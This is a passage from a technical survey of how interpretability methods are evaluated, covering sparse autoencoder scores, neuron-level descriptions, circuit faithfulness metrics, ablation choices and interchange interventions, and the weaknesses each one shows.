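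Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded from a mathematical analysis that this procedure generally fails to find the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third mostly cancel, and the autoencoder recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, then looks weaker than the first. With extreme sparsity, two features are almost never active together, so they rarely cancel.

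### How the automated score works

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version of the score:

1. They ran the model on a large body of text and collected up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly.
2. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what the passages had in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. They assembled 100 test passages. Half activated the feature at various strengths, and half were random passages that did not.
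4. They gave the description to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicted whether each passage activated the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

This is a detection score, because the second model only has to predict whether the feature is active somewhere in the passage. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, distinguishes it from simulation and fuzzing scores. A simulation score is the correlation between the feature's actual strength at each token (a word or piece of a word) and the strength the second model predicts. For a fuzzing score, the second model receives a passage with some tokens marked and labels the marked tokens as fitting the description or not.

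Chen reports fuzzing results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages that the second model accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, combines a detection score with measures of reconstruction and usefulness for other tasks.

All three scores depend on which passages are used in the test. Suppose a feature is active only on passages about dogs, but the first model describes it as "animals". The second model accepts all 50 dog passages. If none of the 50 inactive passages mentions an animal, it rejects them all, and the wrong description gets a perfect score of 1. If ten of the inactive passages are about cats or horses, the second model wrongly accepts them and the score falls to 0.9. If all 50 are about other animals, the score is 0.5, no better than guessing. Randomly chosen inactive passages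 will rarely be about a neighbouring concept, so the usual procedure gives overly high scores to descriptions that are too broad.

### Features that miss what they should respond to

A description can also score well when the feature itself is flawed. For example, a feature described as "dogs" may respond to only a small, arbitrary selection of the passages about dogs. Its most active passages are still about dogs, and random inactive passages rarely are, so the description can get a perfect score. An auditor who used the feature to find every mention of a dog would miss most of them.

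Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this weakness directly. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method uses no description, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

Of 10,000 features sampled from an autoencoder with about a million, 2,061 passed the filters. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Most of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 were also fairly sensitive, but 82 of them (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer.

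The new passages might have been bad imitations. To check, the researchers showed people passages that had failed to activate a feature, without saying where the passages came from. People rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 passages that had failed seemed unrelated.

Average sensitivity fell across seven autoencoder designs as width, the number of features, increased. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "maths" feature may not activate on algebra because algebra has its own feature. Greater width usually improves reconstruction and interpretability scores, so choosing an autoencoder by those scores could mean choosing one with less dependable features. The size of the decline is uncertain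 because the filters removed 79% of features from the widest autoencoders and 51% from the narrowest in the same family.

### Comparing trained features with random ones

Sensitivity measures whether a feature responds consistently, but the model might not use even a consistent feature. To test whether autoencoders find true features, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each sample. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones.

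They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activity)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

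When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other methods still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them came close to only three of the 3,200 true directions. A method can therefore achieve good reconstruction with almost entirely wrong features. TopK's success shows that this failure is avoidable. The researchers attribute that success to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

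Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there the researchers compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. The idea resembles weight randomisation for saliency maps: a score for learned structure should fall when that structure is random. They built three versions:

- With fixed directions, the decoder kept its random starting directions, while the encoder still learned when each feature should be active.
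- With nearly fixed directions, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)
- With a fixed encoder, each feature responded to a random pattern of activity, and only its threshold and its direction were learned.

The version with nearly fixed directions had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also did about as well at causal editing, a test in which researchers copy feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

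The other two versions were clearly worse on some measures. Their explained variance was 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85 for a trained autoencoder and 0.79 for the version with nearly fixed directions. Their editing scores were around 0.6, against 0.72 or more. But they did well at detecting a concept, such as a positive review, from a single feature. At one setting, the version with fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the version with a fixed encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

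The near-match in interpretability is weaker evidence than it first appears. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that start, so "nearly fixed" directions can still learn. The interpretability score also depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and in this version the encoder could learn freely. The version with a fixed encoder is a stricter test of the score, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

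Even so, some features with a random encoder received sensible descriptions and high scores, so a sensible description doesn't prove that training the autoencoder found anything. Chen also notes that sparse autoencoders score almost as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones, possibly because text already has a good deal of structure, which even a random network passes on. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest that a new design should have to beat the partly random versions by a clear margin.

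### Scoring well without the description

Chen found a different problem, in how software assembles the test passages. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing language model features, stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen examined 1,001 of these results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

In an active passage, the software marks every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak in that passage. An inactive passage has no activity to mark, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, based on the average number of active tokens in the active passages. That average includes weakly active tokens, so inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

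A rule can exploit this without using the description or the words in the passage. It outputs "no" if the passage has the number of marks the software gives inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that produced the stored scores. In one test, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right.

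Chen gave this rule the number of marks in inactive passages. A version that inferred this number from the unlabelled passages still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of a newer model, Gemma, the comparison between this version and the language models was inconclusive.

Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those where the feature is active, its activity peaks on the middle token. A rule that predicts activity only on that token, without using the descriptions, had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activity. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, used the descriptions and reached only 0.478 on a smaller set of features.

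The language models may not have used this shortcut. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that active and inactive passages had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of a Llama model that had produced some of the stored scores changed by only 0.001, so that model had apparently not been counting marks. The shortcut therefore limits what we can conclude from a score of 0.84, but it isn't evidence that the published scores are inflated.

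It also concerns the level of scores more than their order. For 49 features, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores on the stored passages with its scores on new passages, which were cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The two rankings correlated at 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the shortcut had reordered the features. This is weak reassurance, because in all 200 trials the test also failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted. Published rankings of features or autoencoders may be right, but this experiment can't confirm them.

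The new passages also gave the best evidence in favour of descriptions. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the real descriptions contained information about when the features were active. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats the score of the best rule that ignores descriptions, and the score for a shuffled description does not.

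SAEBench's detection test shows passages without marks, so the counting rule does not affect it. But the test is as lenient as other detection tests if its inactive passages are too easy to recognize.

### Do higher scores mean more useful features?

Features can be used for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to change what the model writes. Amplifying a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared each one's SAEBench interpretability score with its success at steering.

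A language model judged the steered text from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A rating near zero on any of the three brings the score close to zero, so a feature can't score well by making the model repeat "cake" endlessly.

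The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In roughly 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54. It was slightly negative for those with many active features, though not clearly different from zero.

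Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions of the next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier method, and its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The reason may be the same as for the random baselines. Steering depends on a feature's direction, while the interpretability score depends on when the feature is active, so a feature can be easy to recognise in text and still have little effect on what the model writes.

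### Features and annotated images

Images with detailed annotations allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare features with concepts people have already marked. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds, labeled with traits such as "striped belly," and of everyday scenes, labeled with the objects in them. They trained autoencoders on the internal activity of two vision models.

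For each label, they looked for the feature, or small group of features, whose activity best matched the label across all the photographs, as measured by F1 score. Groups are necessary because an autoencoder may split one concept into several features, such as one for stripes and another for bellies. Larger autoencoders have more chances to match a label by accident, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder when comparing sizes.

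A feature can match a label without representing it. If most birds with striped bellies sit on branches, a feature for branches will match "striped belly" quite well. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a breast that changed from solid to spotted. Their second score measures how the matched features respond:

response score = average change in features for the added attribute − average change in features for the removed attribute

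Suppose across 100 pairs, the features for "spotted" become active in 60 and never switch off, while the features for "solid" switch off in 50 and never become active. The score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. A feature for branches would add nothing to the score, because the branches stay the same.

Both scores were much lower for untrained autoencoders and for random activity, and the response score fell almost to zero. Three other measures did not separate the conditions reliably. One rates a feature by how similar its most activating images are, and it hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Another measures how well an autoencoder preserves which images are close together, and it was higher for untrained autoencoders.

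The best autoencoder sometimes depended on which of the two new scores was used. For the TopK design on birds, larger autoencoders matched the labels better, but the response score peaked early and then dropped sharply as size increased. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across autoencoders when the researchers matched groups of features. The researchers recommend using autoencoders of moderate size and reporting both scores.

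This method still depends on the annotations, so a feature for something nobody labelled gets no credit, even if the vision model relies on it. The response score shows that a feature tracks a property of the picture, which is better evidence than a match, but it doesn't show that the vision model uses the feature to reach its answers.

### Are individual neurons understandable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study, but several groups challenged that view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If people can also understand them, neurons have a clear advantage because they are parts of the model itself and can't be artifacts of an auxiliary network.

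The boldest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and only 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata contrasts them with two results from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 on a rating scale, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the other, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

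The 90% comes from preliminary audits of what each neuron responds to. Cammarata says the number depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing, and advises against relying on the exact figure. He attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons whose responses broadened in small steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

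The history makes the neuron's behaviour reasonable in hindsight, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted the last step. Judging that a neuron's activations are related is therefore a weaker test than predicting them. Almost any set of examples could also count as related if the idea of relatedness is flexible enough.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, test prediction. They had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another Qwen model and write descriptions of them. A language model then used the descriptions in three ways:

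- It predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated strong activity token by token. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and put the simulated activity in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

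The dog example applies directly to the 95%. Random text rarely includes a neighbouring concept, so an accurate description and one that is much too broad could both reach that figure. The figure is also best compared with the one for random directions in the same network, a baseline that Tigges and colleagues use when they analyse what neurons do. Overly broad descriptions are less likely to explain the other two results, because such a description would simulate activity in the wrong places, and passages written from it would often fail to activate the neuron. The repair test also checks the effect on the model's output, which an ordinary detection score doesn't measure, but it covers only strong activity, where the researchers found that neurons were easiest to describe.

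In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they contribute to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the word "John". A score based on activity would make this neuron look incoherent, even though its effect on the output is simple.

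By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90% because it counts individual cases, so it could miss a neuron that did one thing in one context and something unrelated in another. It also relies on the J-lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise can corrupt the J-lens's readings and propose an improved version. Besides using these readings, Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

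A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons for safety work, choosing them by their descriptions, most activating passages and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shortcuts in the construction of fuzzing tests can't explain these results, because the neurons had to work on a separate task. But because the neurons were selected for a purpose, the results can't show what share of all neurons is understandable.

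A description that holds for ordinary text may not be enough for safety, because it may not cover what a neuron does in unexpected situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations.

The number of neurons a reader would have to consider also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of the network they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token if error could rise by the same amount. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to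 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But even if every neuron had an accurate description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand how a model chose one token.

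## Do scores for circuits show that the mechanism has been found?

Research on circuits tries to find out how neurons work together to produce an answer, which descriptions of single neurons do not explain. Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating parts of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, an approach similar to removal scores for inputs.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On sentences of this kind, the model gives the right name ("Mary") a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The proposed circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce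 later heads' attention to "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

### Necessity, sufficiency, completeness and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour after researchers ablate the rest of the network, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. Minimality matters because the whole network is trivially sufficient and complete.

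Researchers usually call the score for sufficiency "faithfulness" and calculate it from logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The version in Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measures how much of this difference the circuit recovers:

recovery = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

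Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with the circuit alone. Recovery is 3.6/4.0 = 90%. Arora and colleagues add a completeness score, which applies the same formula with the circuit ablated and the rest of the network kept, so 0 is the best result. If the rest of the network gives a logit difference of 1.0, the completeness score is 1.0/4.0 = 25%.

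Both scores can be perfect for a circuit that leaves out important parts. Suppose the parts' contributions to the logit difference add up, with the circuit contributing 4.0, one omitted part +2 and another −2. The full model and the circuit alone both give 4.0, so recovery is 100%. Ablating the circuit leaves +2 − 2 = 0, so completeness is also perfect. But ablating only the first omitted part would lower the full model's logit difference to 2.0, and ablating only the second would raise it to 6.0. On an input that activates just one of them, the circuit would predict the wrong logit difference.

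Real networks contain opposing parts. Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently make the right name less likely, and they speculate that these heads help the model hedge. They also found backup heads that copy the name only after researchers ablate the heads that normally do so. These backups make it hard to test whether the usual heads are necessary, because ablating the usual heads does less damage than their normal role would suggest. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the most demanding tests.

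Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" mixes two aims: finding the parts that help with a task, and reproducing everything the model does, including its errors. They propose a score for each, calculated over circuits of many sizes. The first, CPR, is the area under the recovery curve, and the second, CMD, is the area between that curve and 100%. In the example, adding only the +2 part to the circuit raises recovery to 150%, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD can therefore reveal opposing parts if one is added to the circuit before the other, but not if both are left out.

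### How the ablation changes the score

Ablating a component means replacing its activity with zero, its average activity over many sentences (mean ablation) or its activity on one altered sentence (resample ablation). Researchers must also decide whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and at which positions in the text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six such choices and found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

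Wang and colleagues measured a recovery of 87% for their circuit, using mean ablation on components at particular positions. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other ways. Ablating connections instead of components gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100% at the specified positions. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections and positions, which makes this the closest test of what they proposed. Resample ablation and ablating every position in the text both tended to lower the scores, and some combinations gave scores below 0%.

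A circuit's score can also depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and reversing the order raised their circuit's score substantially. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A good average therefore doesn't show that the circuit reproduces the model on a typical sentence.

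Some of the variation arises because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a model made by *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a readable program directly into the weights of a small transformer. The program calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries information about each character's position. Setting the connection to zero (zero ablation) destroys this information, but replacing its activity with its activity on another text (resample ablation) does not, because the positions are the same in every text. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

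An earlier evaluation used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but resample ablation in the three search methods it tested, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both, all three methods found the correct circuit perfectly. For the sentences about Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next, and mean ablation for those who take that prediction as given. This reasoning justifies reporting the ablation method with each score, but it doesn't explain why the order of averaging should matter.

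The choice of sentences adds further uncertainty. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits, found by an automatic search, that contain 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a recovery of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. A circuit found on another variant of the task scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, so the search had missed a better circuit for them. With scores this low even on the type of sentence used to find the circuit, the results can't show how well a good circuit would transfer to other types.

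### Testing a stated algorithm

Recovery measures whether a set of parts is enough to reproduce the model's behavior, but not whether each part does what researchers think it does. Two stricter methods test an explicit hypothesis about what the parts do.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a part of the network by replacing the part's activity with its activity on an input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checking that the behaviour stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes this procedure. For example, if the hypothesis is that a head signals only the position of the repeated name, researchers could replace its activity with its activity on a sentence that has other names in the same order. If the output changes, the head was also carrying other information that affected the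 output. The full method traces every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

An interchange intervention copies activity from one run of a network into another to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose a network receives four letters and must decide whether the first two match each other and the last two match each other, or neither pair matches. It answers "yes" in both of those cases and "no" otherwise. The hypothesis is that it checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For A A B C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, the first pair doesn't match. If researchers copy the activity that supposedly represents the first pair's result from the D E F F run into the A A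 B C run, the network should treat both pairs as not matching and answer "yes".

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the standard score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately. IIA is a much more demanding test than recovery, because the network's output must change in the way the algorithm predicts. But the result depends on how researchers find the activity to swap.

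A network may spread a variable such as "the first two letters match" over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's activity into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that stand for the variable, then convert the activity back. The map is usually linear, which limits it to operations such as rotation.

### When many explanations pass

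In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

In one network, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations such as AND and OR to its neurons. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. It found 159 different matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

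Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

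These are toy networks, and language models may be more constrained because they perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales. They also question whether uniqueness is always necessary. An explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it may be enough for a practical purpose, but it would not be enough for an auditor who needs to know which of two algorithms a model uses, if the two differ on untested inputs.

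Interchange interventions have a further problem if the alignment map is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited set of examples.

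Their experiments show that researchers can sometimes learn such a map. They tested an algorithm for the two-name task on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A flexible non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on examples outside its training set. These models had learned nothing, so the perfect score can't mean that they had learned the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose as the model learned the task. Flexible maps did not always score well, though. On a task like the four-letter one, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map.

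This creates a dilemma, because a linear map can miss information that the network stores non-linearly, but a flexible map may fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Testing the same map on an untrained network, as others have done for sparse autoencoders, would at least show how much of the score comes from the map.

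### Tests on networks with known circuits

Models made with Tracr have a known mechanism, so researchers can use them to test whether a search method finds the right circuit. But their weights come from a compiler rather than training, and *Tracr* acknowledges that they are less realistic than ordinary transformers. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that researchers trained to implement known circuits, most of which Tracr generated. On these models, ACDC, which tests connections by ablating them one at a time, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than a method that learns which parts to switch off, and about as good as a faster gradient-based method.

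Each model in *InterpBench* implements only one algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. A method that fails on the *InterpBench* models is therefore unlikely to work on a large language model, but success on them does not guarantee that it will.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues covers four tasks and five models. One model was trained to contain a known circuit for the task with two names, so the benchmark can check whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. The other four are ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown, so the benchmark uses CPR and CMD for them. It also has a private test set with names that do not occur in the public data.

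The benchmark has a second track for finding variables inside a model, scored with interchange interventions. Linear alignment maps trained for this task did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition using the benchmark, combining several search methods improved the circuits, and non-linear maps substantially improved the scores for variables. Sutter and colleagues' results make the higher variable scores hard to interpret, because a more flexible map can raise the score without revealing more about the model.

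Researchers can also use known circuits to find errors in circuit-tracing tools. One such tool is the transcoder, an auxiliary network that uses a few active features to imitate one layer of a model. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers trace circuits through a transcoder's features and treat these circuits as descriptions of the original model.

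*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this practice on a small network with hand-set weights that takes four inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the pieces of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table and supplied the final answer directly. The traced circuit therefore showed one step, even though the network needs two and can't compute the answer when its second-layer neuron is ablated.

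The transcoder's training encouraged this error by rewarding accurate outputs and penalising active features. A feature that is already active can contribute to a later layer with little extra penalty, so skipping the middle step is penalised less than representing it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour, but without ground truth nobody can tell which is right. Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, describes a similar problem in a simpler model that computes absolute values, where a transcoder can match the model's outputs while using a different mechanism.

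### What a small circuit shows

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". Earlier comparisons had found much larger neuron circuits, which was a common argument for sparse autoencoders, but those comparisons measured each layer's output after the network had mixed its neurons' activity together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method then closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect recovery and completeness scores.

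The result removes one reason for preferring autoencoders and shows that the behaviour depends mainly on a small share of the neurons. But a circuit also includes connections, which were far more numerous. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well as neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the behaviour.

A small circuit can also be hard to understand. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that those groups do what their labels suggest, but it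 leaves the other 234 neurons unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Sparsity is also poor evidence that a circuit is the right one. It did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' networks, and it favoured the wrong explanation in the cross-layer transcoder. The same caution applies to weight-sparse models, which researchers train to have few connections.

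### A five-part evaluation

Barez and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of single scores with a framework that has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of intervening on the parts? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
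| Stability | Do the findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Agreement between circuits found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | Gain in correct predictions over having no explanation |

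Specificity is the least familiar of these measures. It compares the effect of ablating a circuit on the target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of effects on all the tested behaviours

Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour, ignoring direction, divided by the sum of the sizes of the effects on all behaviours tested, including the target. If ablating a circuit changes the score for the target by 3 and the scores for two other behaviours by 0.5 each, specificity is 3/4 = 0.75. A low value may mean that the circuit is a general-purpose part of the network and that removing it would damage almost any behaviour. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size.

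The framework would catch several of the problems described above. Comparing importance scores with the effects of separate ablations could reveal the omitted parts that contribute +2 and −2, provided researchers also test parts outside the circuit. Testing the circuit on paraphrases would show whether it depends on one wording. The last dimension uses the same before-and-after comparison as Hase and Bansal's study, so a circuit can do well on it only if it helps people.

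Barez and colleagues say that their measures are not the only correct ones and that any pass mark would be partly arbitrary. A full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies, especially since it requires human participants, and a method that does well on one task may do badly on another. They advise researchers to report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, but give no rule for weighing a circuit that is causally valid but unstable against one that is stable but not causally valid.

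More than one circuit can also pass the causal tests. If two random seeds lead to different passing circuits, the stability score will be low, but it will not show which one the model uses, or whether it uses both.

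## Do scores for a model's own explanations measure what the explanation tells us?

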